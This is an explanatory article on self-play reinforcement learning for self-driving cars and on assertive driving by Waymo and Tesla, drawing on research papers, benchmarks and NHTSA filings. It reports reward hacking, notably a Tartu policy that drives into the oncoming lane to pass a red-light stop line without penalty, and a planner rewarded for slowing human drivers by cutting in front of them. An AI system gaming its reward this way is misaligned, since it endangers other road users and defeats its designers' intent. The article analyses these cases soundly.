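With every car set to prioritize safety, Gigaflow's traffic averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers note that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulated cars drove among careful copies of themselves, with less random disturbance than in training.

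Tests among other kinds of traffic are more informative. In 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed 104 to the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the policy's car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. Although the developers were judging their own policy, there is little sign that it forces its way through traffic.

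### What a collision costs a careless driver

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask and two colleagues tried a similar method on a map of their own city. Their reward shows in detail how a setting produces an aggressive driver. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. If it hits another vehicle, its reward is

R = −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*)

where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *C* is a random number between 0 and 1. Each car has up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit. The table compares two drivers that hit another vehicle at 10 metres per second.

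| | Careless driver, C = 0.05 | Careful driver, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 1 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Equivalent in waypoints | 0.4 | 8 |
| What happens next | It drives on | Its run ends |

After a collision, the careless driver loses about two seconds' worth of progress. The careful driver loses as much as it could earn from a full set of waypoints, and it also forfeits any waypoints it hasn't reached, because its run ends. Sisask stops a car after a collision if *C* is at least 0.5, to imitate a real crash. About half of the drivers have a lower *C* and can carry on.

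Suppose each driver will miss its next waypoint unless it pulls into a small gap, and let *p* be the chance that this causes a collision. The careless driver still reaches the waypoint after a collision, so, assuming that it pays the penalty once and isn't slowed down, it can expect:

0.25 − 0.1*p*

This is positive even when *p* is 1, so the careless driver should pull out even if it is certain to hit someone. The careful driver gets the waypoint only if there is no collision:

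0.25(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 0.25 − 2.25*p*

It should pull out only if the risk is below about 11 per cent, or less if it has other waypoints to lose.

The careless driver is dangerous, but it isn't necessarily hostile by the working test, because the gap it takes would be just as valuable to it if the other car were indestructible. Its behavior is closer to the "disregard for safety" in Finley and colleagues' definition of aggressive driving. It becomes hostile when the move works only because the other driver brakes hard to avoid a crash. The careless driver then gains from forcing an emergency stop, even though its reward includes nothing for frightening other drivers.

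### Do the settings change how the cars drive?

A network given different reward weights won't necessarily use them. To check whether it did, Sisask recorded collisions during the last tenth of a training run and compared them with the drivers' values of *C*.

Pairs in which both drivers had a *C* below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of pairs but accounted for 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the drivers had a *C* below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of pairs should include such a driver. If one driver was careless, it made little difference how careful the other was. Sisask suggests that this is because avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone.

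Leaving the road showed a different pattern. Drivers with a very low penalty for it left the road more often, but raising the penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no difference. Drivers probably gained little by hitting the edge of the road, so even a moderate penalty was enough to prevent it.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used reward conditioning to make aggressive, normal and cautious versions of one policy. They tested each version among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that speeds a car up towards a target speed unless it gets too close to the car in front. The aggressive version reached its goal most often, but it also had the most collisions and gave the least comfortable ride. The cautious version had slightly more collisions than the normal one, which the researchers attributed to hesitation in dense traffic.

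Some of what looks aggressive beside a cautious policy may be ordinary human driving. The aggressive version followed the recorded paths of human drivers most closely, with an average error of 7.3 metres in the harder scenarios, compared with 9.5 for the normal version and 9.8 for the cautious one. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to its target speed, which was nearer to the average speed in the recordings.

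### Traffic rules the cars didn't learn

Sisask tested the Tartu policies with every reward weight at its maximum, so the test cars had the strongest incentive to avoid collisions. The cars still broke traffic rules, particularly in CARLA, a driving simulator that the policies had not trained in.

The researchers watched 110 red-light violations. About 84 per cent happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. In CARLA, a car that had already crossed the line when the light turned red could still be in violation if it hadn't fully entered the junction. In the other 16 per cent, the car moved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car could pass a red light without being penalised for crossing the line.

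Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. GT Sophy similarly exploited gaps in Sony AI's blame rules, but it gained by pushing opponents aside. The Tartu car could gain by driving around a red light even with nobody else there. Doing so would endanger anyone coming the other way, but it isn't hostile, because the car doesn't benefit from the danger.

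The researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations:

| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| There was nobody the car needed to yield to | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

The researchers didn't penalise the policy for passing a stop sign without stopping. The Tartu map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and most of these signs in the city are yield signs, so the researchers didn't want the car to stop when the road was clear. Most of the violations are therefore behaviour they intended. In the dangerous 14 per cent, or about 16 cases, the car failed to give way when it needed to.

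Another test shows that the policy hadn't learned who has priority. Sisask set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter.

A human who repeatedly pulled out in front of main-road traffic would look aggressive, and the working test counts taking someone else's priority as a loss to them. But these cars behaved almost identically when no line was visible, so they were probably using something else, such as position or speed, to decide who went first. This works among cars that share the same habits, but it could be dangerous among drivers who expect cars on the side road to wait.

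The results for pedestrians were also mixed. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind them in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. The reward included nothing for yielding to pedestrians, so any yielding came from avoiding collisions, and a car can avoid hitting someone without letting them go first.

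The policy learned some driving conventions without a specific reward for them. It started in the wrong lane for a turn in 128 scenarios, and changed lanes before turning in all but one. However, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which another driver could easily mistake for cutting in.

Gigaflow's policy, trained with the same general approach, scored better and committed almost no red-light or stop-sign violations on the same CARLA routes. It had ten times as many parameters as the Tartu policies and far more training, including on variants of CARLA's maps. The reward may also have differed, because the main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, while the appendix describes only a penalty for crossing a line at a red light.

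Sisask suggests closing the red-light loophole by adding a further penalty for driving through a junction on red. Yielding is harder to address because the researchers have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way. Sony AI had the same difficulty when assigning blame.

### Driving among unfamiliar traffic

A policy trained by self-play has learned how copies of itself respond. To test how well such a policy drives among other drivers, Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, which runs the same policy in several kinds of traffic. They selected 1,000 difficult scenarios from recordings of real roads, with merges, turns across traffic and blocked lanes.

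A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table compares a self-play policy with PDM, a planner that follows hand-written rules.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cars trained by the same self-play method | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Aggressive cars made by reward conditioning | 58.4 | 34.0 |
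| Cautious cars made by reward conditioning | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Cars using the Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed human trajectories | 38.8 | 20.6 |

The self-play policy scored highest in traffic made up of other self-play cars. The rule-based planner had never trained with other cars, yet its score also fell in traffic that was less familiar to the self-play policy. When replayed human drivers replaced the self-play traffic, the self-play policy's score fell by 35 per cent and the planner's by 29 per cent. Most of the drop may therefore come from the traffic being harder to deal with. Cautious cars, for example, can block the way by not moving.

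Replayed human drivers are especially difficult for the policy because each car follows its recorded path even if another car is in the way. A human would usually brake, so the score of 38.8 doesn't show how well the policy would drive among real people.

Collisions that the policy caused are better evidence of a mismatch. It caused the fewest in self-play traffic and the most among replayed cars. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the policy at intervals during 100 billion steps of training. It caused almost no collisions in self-play traffic but roughly ten times as many among cars using the Intelligent Driver Model, and this higher rate did not fall steadily with training. A more detailed reward that included comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

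Gigaflow's five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenarios suggest the mismatch isn't inevitable, since most of that traffic also used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. But its scenarios weren't chosen for their difficulty, and its training was about ten times as long and included a range of driving styles, whereas the self-play policy in the table had only one simple reward. Distelzweig and colleagues describe reward conditioning as a highly effective way to reduce the gap, though it needs a lot of training and developers have to choose the range of weights.

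### Misjudgement or hostility?

A policy that causes more collisions among drivers it did not train with may be misjudging them, or it may have learned to drive aggressively. The careful Tartu driver from the earlier example shows how misjudgement can arise. Suppose that in training, other cars fail to make room in only 1 per cent of its merges, so pulling into the gap gains it 0.23 points on average. If human drivers fail to make room 20 per cent of the time, the same move loses it 0.2 points on average. The policy may keep making the move because it learned among cars that nearly always braked.

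This driver is making a mistake as measured by its own reward, whereas a hostile driver would gain from what it did. Letting the policy continue learning among the new drivers could distinguish the two cases. If it had misjudged them, it should learn to wait. If it was gaining by forcing them to brake, it should keep doing so as long as they gave way.

The collisions in BehaviorBench look more like misjudgement than aggression, since a collision ends the run before the car reaches its goal. But collision counts include only the moves that failed. A policy could force its way past several cars for each one it hit, and the successes would count as good driving. To detect this, researchers would need to measure how often other cars had to brake sharply and whether those cars had priority.

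The Tartu policy is a clearer example of relying on cooperation, and the researchers list relying too heavily on it among the policy's main weaknesses. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither moved, because the CARLA car wasn't programmed to make room. In another test, Sisask examined 56 failures and found that in 11 per cent of them the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle then hit it. Yet two copies of the policy had no collisions in the 63 junction encounters.

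### Keeping self-play close to human driving

One remedy is to penalize the policy for driving differently from people. Human-regularized PPO, or HR-PPO, first trains a model to imitate recorded drivers. It then trains the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the learning algorithm that Gigaflow and many other systems use, and adds a penalty for departing from the imitation model. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model of human driving, which receives information about the whole scene, and also rewards the policy for choosing actions that a human would probably take.

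The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_human(a) )

The sum runs over the available actions, π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing action *a*, and π_human(a) is the human model's. Training subtracts β × *D*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people push into a certain gap 10 per cent of the time and otherwise wait, and pushing in earns the policy 1 point more than waiting. Without the penalty, the policy would always push in. With β = 1, it does best to push in about 23 per cent of the time, and with β = 1/3, about 69 per cent. The penalty pulls the policy towards human habits but doesn't forbid anything. It also can't make the policy drive more politely than the people in the recordings, so recordings full of tailgating would encourage tailgating.

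*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) collected results for these methods on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic. The paper's own method, also called TerraZero, uses self-play without human driving data.

| Method | Uses recorded human driving | Realism | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | No | 0.710 | 0.038 |
| HR-PPO | Yes | 0.716 | 0.044 |
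| SPACeR | Yes | 0.741 | 0.036 |
| TerraZero | No | 0.740 | 0.006 |
| CAT-K, an imitation model | Yes | 0.766 | 0.060 |

HR-PPO made little difference to realism. SPACeR made a larger difference, but its collision rate was almost the same as plain self-play's. The imitation model was the most realistic and had the most collisions, so a high realism score on this benchmark clearly does not mean that a policy drives safely.

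The benchmark is part of the cause. Chang and colleagues found that it can lower a car's score for safely going straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. If sensor errors make two recorded cars appear to collide, a simulated car can score better by repeating the collision.

The method also requires recordings of human driving and a separate model trained on them. But the model doesn't have to be very good. SPACeR reached a realism score of 0.732 with a small model that scored only 0.636 itself.

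Chang and colleagues identify another source of unnatural driving. Rewarding a car only for reaching its goal encourages it to accelerate too hard. Once they added the human model, they could remove the goal reward without making the driving less realistic. Removing it may also help reduce pushiness, since a car that isn't rewarded for reaching a goal has less to gain by taking a gap from another driver.

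### Adding other kinds of driver

Developers can also make the training traffic more varied. TerraZero mixes vehicles that follow hand-written rules into the self-play traffic. Some use the Intelligent Driver Model with assertive, default or cautious settings, which can change partway through an episode. The simulator also includes roadworks, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road away from crossings. The learning policy therefore trains among road users that don't all respond as it would.

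On nuPlan's val14, a standard planner test built from recorded traffic, TerraZero scored 94.19 out of 100 and Gigaflow 93.8. On InterPlan, a harder test with roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, TerraZero scored 70.87, compared with 42.1 for Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the varied traffic helped, because TerraZero also differs from the other systems in its maps, inputs and training method. Both tests use the Intelligent Driver Model to control the surrounding cars, and TerraZero had trained with such cars. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that testing a policy against the kind of traffic it trained with can hide overfitting. They also show that a simple rule-based planner can score over 92 on val14, so small differences near the top of that test are weak evidence of how a car handles conflict.

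### Rule-based planners and hard limits

Another approach gives rules priority over the learned policy. Distelzweig and colleagues combined their self-play policy with the rule-based planner PDM. At each step, PDM generates 15 paths and checks them for collisions and progress. If none is acceptable, the system simulates the self-play policy's most promising actions for one second each and chooses the best.

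This check projects other vehicles forward at their current speed. A move that avoids a collision within that second only because someone else brakes therefore counts as a crash and scores zero. This should discourage some of the most aggressive moves, but it may also reject a normal merge where the other driver would have willingly made room.

| InterPlan measure | Self-play policy alone | With the rule-based planner |
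|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Comfort | 11.3 | 88.8 |
| Progress along the route | 69.6 | 44.1 |

The combination was much safer and more comfortable, but it made less progress. Its overall score hardly changed, at 43.2 compared with 42.1.

Hard safety limits are a stronger safeguard, because the learned policy can't override them. In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed splitting a self-driving car's decisions between a learned policy and a planner that did not learn. The policy would decide what the car should do, including whether to give way to each nearby vehicle or go ahead of it. The planner would then find a path within fixed safety limits.

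They argued that a collision penalty alone is a poor way to prevent rare accidents. Suppose a policy earns about 1 point per run and crashes once in a million runs. The penalty has to be around a million points for crashes to matter as much as the points it earns. But a penalty that large makes the learning signal extremely noisy. If the policy learns from batches of 10,000 runs, 99 per cent of the batches will contain no crash, and a single crash will lower a batch's average by 100 points.

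Hard limits avoid this problem, but somebody has to write them correctly. A limit on crossing a stop line would not have kept the Tartu car out of the oncoming lane. Limits on distance also don't protect vehicles or cyclists that the car hasn't detected. If the limits are too strict, the car may never find a gap in heavy traffic. And a car can be hostile without breaking a limit, for instance by repeatedly moving towards another lane so that drivers there slow down.

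### Have these policies driven on public roads?

The published results for these policies come from simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation, and that developers will need to transfer such policies to real vehicles before making claims about how well they work on the road. Both Chang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report scores on simulated benchmarks, although some scenarios start from recordings of real traffic.

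The Tartu project has the most definite plan for a road test. Sisask and colleagues want to put their policy in a real car in the city, but had not done so as of August 2026. They consider its collision rate too high and its rule-following too inconsistent. The policy also trained with perfect information about nearby vehicles, whereas a real car has to deal with hidden objects and sensor errors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* addresses this last problem by using self-play to train end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, and reports that they improve with more training.

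It is unclear whether anyone has tested such a policy on a public road without publishing the results. SPACeR and TerraZero both come from Applied Intuition, which develops software for self-driving vehicles and has the means to run such a test, as do other companies. To show whether the policy drove aggressively, its developers would need to report how often other drivers had to brake for it and who had the right of way, as well as the number of collisions.

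## Where does assertive driving on public roads come from?

Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's driver-assistance system have both driven more boldly since 2025, and in the clearest cases the companies intended this. Waymo says it has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", and Tesla lets drivers choose a faster, pushier style from a menu. Neither company is known to have trained its cars to compete with one another, but both publish too little about their current software to rule it out.

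### How Waymo's driving changed

In the first half of 2025, people in San Francisco began to notice Waymo's cars driving more assertively. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes a ride that a San Francisco Chronicle reporter took with William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been studying the cars. The cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as most human drivers do even where it is technically illegal. By December, they would also cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites reports of cars at four-way junctions setting off alongside the car next to them instead of waiting their turn.

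These reports are anecdotes and don't show how often the cars do such things. The Wall Street Journal's example of a car rolling through an intersection came from a woman who had heard about it from a friend. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) attributes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns to the same change in programming, but the change may not explain all of them. A car can make an illegal U-turn because it missed a sign, and Waymo says its software still aims to follow the rules of the road.

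Most of the reported behaviour is assertive or unlawful without being hostile. Rolling through a stop sign on an empty road disadvantages no one, and crossing a double line does so only if an oncoming driver has to brake. The four-way junction is the most doubtful case because the car may have taken another driver's turn, but it is unclear from the reports who had priority.

### Why make a car assertive?

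Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company needed more assertive cars to expand in San Francisco because the city gets busy. In the passage that Human Progress reprinted, he says cars become disruptive when they are too passive. One passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. Passive cars can also hold up other traffic. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) describes a Waymo that stopped in an intersection for safety reasons just before 9 a.m. and backed up traffic until staff moved it.

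Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once. Ludwick gives the example of a driver stuck behind a stopped truck, who shouldn't cross the double line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority, either by writing that into the software or by choosing the examples and rewards the car learns from.

Even where the rules are clear, a little extra caution can cause a long delay. Suppose a car is waiting to turn onto a road where vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of *q* per second. If it insists on a gap of *T* seconds, its average wait is

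W = (e^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*

With one vehicle every four seconds on average, the waits are:

| Gap the car insists on | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 64 seconds |

People can take advantage of a car that always yields, as a hawk does of a dove in the hawk-dove game. In 2018, the urban-planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued that automated cars might make very slow progress through busy cities because pedestrians would know the cars would always stop.

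These are good reasons to avoid extreme caution, but they don't justify every shortcut. A car can discourage people from exploiting it by edging forward when it has priority, without threatening to hit anyone. Small risks also matter more in a large fleet. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, said in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a manoeuvre made once every thousand miles happens 2,000 times a week.

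### How courtesy led cars past school buses

Some of Waymo's most serious traffic violations apparently began as considerate driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, then turned and drove past the bus's extended stop arm on the other side.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for a group of these violations. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. While waiting for a stopped bus, a car with this software sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on. The features already existed before this release,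 but they hadn't caused this problem until the prediction method changed.

A parent watching this would reasonably call it aggressive. But if Waymo's explanation is right, the car drove this way to spare another vehicle a delay and gained nothing from the danger to the children, so its behavior would not meet the working test for hostility.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus would take priority over keeping out of the way. But Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, including some after the recall.

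At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

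In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the agency had closed its original evaluation earlier that week and that the NTSB was still investigating. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but police can cite only the violations they learn about, and the period includes the summer holidays.

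Waymo also recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed (NHTSA, 2026). The problem seems more like a failure to recognize the closure than an attempt to get ahead of other traffic.

### Tesla's selectable driving styles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called Mad Max. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes release notes describing "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile. Tesla tested a mode with the same name in 2018 but withdrew it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*.

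At least part of the assertiveness in these profiles comes from Tesla, which designed the options, and from the driver, who selects one. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable an earlier feature that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Engineers had specified the conditions under which the feature worked, such as detecting no relevant moving cars or pedestrians nearby, so the cars hadn't learned this violation through competition.

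Jalopnik's headline about Tesla's Mad Max mode is misleading. NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information and that the human driver remained fully responsible (Carrier Management, 2025). The agency had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Mad Max came out nine days later, so it can't explain any of the 58 reports NHTSA had already collected, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

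Some of the red-light violations look more like misread signals than assertive driving. In at least some of them, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. We would expect assertive driving to cause violations at many intersections. Repeated failures at one suggest that the system misread something about it, such as which signal applied to which lane, although NHTSA hasn't established this.

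Other reports describe cars entering lanes for oncoming traffic or going straight ahead from a turn-only lane. An impatient driver might do either to save time, but so might a driver who misread the markings. Perception failures can also lead to crashes. According to Jalopnik, in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed for a separate investigation into FSD's performance in glare, fog and dust, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

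By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports about traffic violations. It asked Tesla to explain what caused the violations by 19 January 2026 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation in October 2026 but reported no recall or other outcome.

The petition in that headline covers about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, which allegedly exceeded speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. The agency opened its review on 9 October 2026 but has not yet decided whether to investigate. UA.News gives a deadline of around 21 January 2027. In Europe, Tesla has promised that its cars won't exceed the speed limit by more than 10 per cent, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas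 robottaxi under lupp*. If Tesla can keep that promise, at least some of its cars' speeding depends on settings that Tesla controls.

### What the companies have disclosed about training

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (2018) trained a network on about 30 million examples of human driving. It found that copying people was not enough, so it added artificial mistakes for the network to recover from and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Lu, Fu and colleagues, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, which made the policy more reliable in difficult situations. Waymo said in December 2025 that it also uses reinforcement learning to develop its current driving system, with a simulator and a "critic" that evaluates driving.

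Tesla has emphasized imitation. Its release notes for FSD version 12 describe a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. In 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a learned simulator that could also support reinforcement learning. His description doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the driving in customers' cars.

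A car can learn to drive assertively without any competition, either by imitating people who roll through stop signs or by training on a reward that favours progress over caution. Engineers can also make a car more assertive directly by reducing the gap in traffic it requires before it pulls out.

None of these accounts describes rewarding one car for another's loss. But a car that never trained against a rival could still learn to exploit simulated drivers that always brake. Outsiders could rule this out only if they knew how the simulated drivers respond and what the car's reward includes.

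| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | It wanted more assertive cars, and uses imitation and reinforcement learning | It offers faster driving profiles, and trained a network on human driving |
| Reasonable inference | Engineers changed rules, rewards or training data to make the cars bolder | Choosing a profile changes settings or inputs that affect the car's driving |
| Undisclosed | Which change caused which manoeuvre, and the reward weights | How a profile affects the network, and how much reinforcement learning contributes |

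### Cutting in without competitive training

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that planning can lead a car to cut in to make someone slow down, even if the car has never trained against a rival.

Planners usually predicted where other cars would go and tried to stay out of their way. Sadigh and colleagues' planner instead calculated how a human driver would respond to each move it might make. If *u*_A is the automated car's action and *u*_B is the human's, the calculation is:

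*u*_B*(*u*_A) = the *u*_B that maximizes R_B(*u*_A, *u*_B)

*u*_A* = the *u*_A that maximizes R_A(*u*_A, *u*_B*(*u*_A))

The first line predicts the human's best response to a given move by the automated car, and the second gives the car's best move, taking that response into account. The researchers set the car's reward, R_A. They estimated the human's reward, R_B, from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice.

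Suppose the automated car is travelling at 13 metres per second and is planning to move into a lane where a human is 15 metres behind it, travelling at 15 metres per second. If the human keeps that speed, the gap will shrink to 7 metres in four seconds, so a planner that requires 10 metres will wait. But if the human responds to the merge by slowing steadily to 13 metres per second over two seconds, the gap will shrink by only 2 metres, to 13 metres, so a planner that predicts this response will pull in.

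Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with ten people who drove in a simple simulator using a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, they gave the automated car extra reward for making the human drive slowly. The car moved in front of the human's car, and people drove significantly more slowly than they did without that reward. With different rewards, the same method could influence which lane people chose, or make the automated car back up slightly at an intersection to encourage a person to go first.

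The cut-in was hostile by the working test, because the automated car would have gained no extra reward by moving in front of a recorded car that could not slow down. The researchers had rewarded the car directly for slowing the person down, and its planner did this by cutting in. A simulator test with ten people is weak evidence of how drivers would react on a real road, where some might speed up to close the gap.

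Waymo's problem with school buses also shows that predictions can change how a car drives even when its aims stay the same. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its planner calculates human reactions the way Sadigh and colleagues' planner did.

### Why crash rates can't settle the cause

According to The Wall Street Journal, Waymo says its cars have had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. This is evidence about the cars' overall safety, but it is weak evidence about whether assertiveness made them more or less safe. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and a cautious automated car has 0.1. If assertive driving doubles the car's rate to 0.2, it still has 90 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers.

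Another difficulty is that most of Waymo's 100 million driverless miles, the total given by The Wall Street Journal, probably came before the change in driving style. NHTSA says the company passed that total in July 2025, only a few months after observers noticed the change. A fair comparison would run the old and new software on the same streets in the same traffic.

Crash totals, like the collision counts in BehaviorBench, leave out aggression that succeeds without a collision. Some crashes are also poor evidence of assertiveness. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a stopped vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave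 near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. The crash total doesn't show whether the car was driving too assertively by going 17 miles per hour on a street with schoolchildren nearby.

Even a clear rise in crashes after a software update wouldn't show whether the cause was imitation, reinforcement learning or a setting chosen by an engineer. Records of individual decisions would be more useful. NHTSA asked Waymo for its cars' planned paths, their predictions about other road users, and an explanation of each decision that led to a violation or crash. It also asked both companies to explain relevant changes to their software. These records could show why a car pulled out when it did, but NHTSA didn't specifically ask in either letter what opponents or rewards the company used in training.
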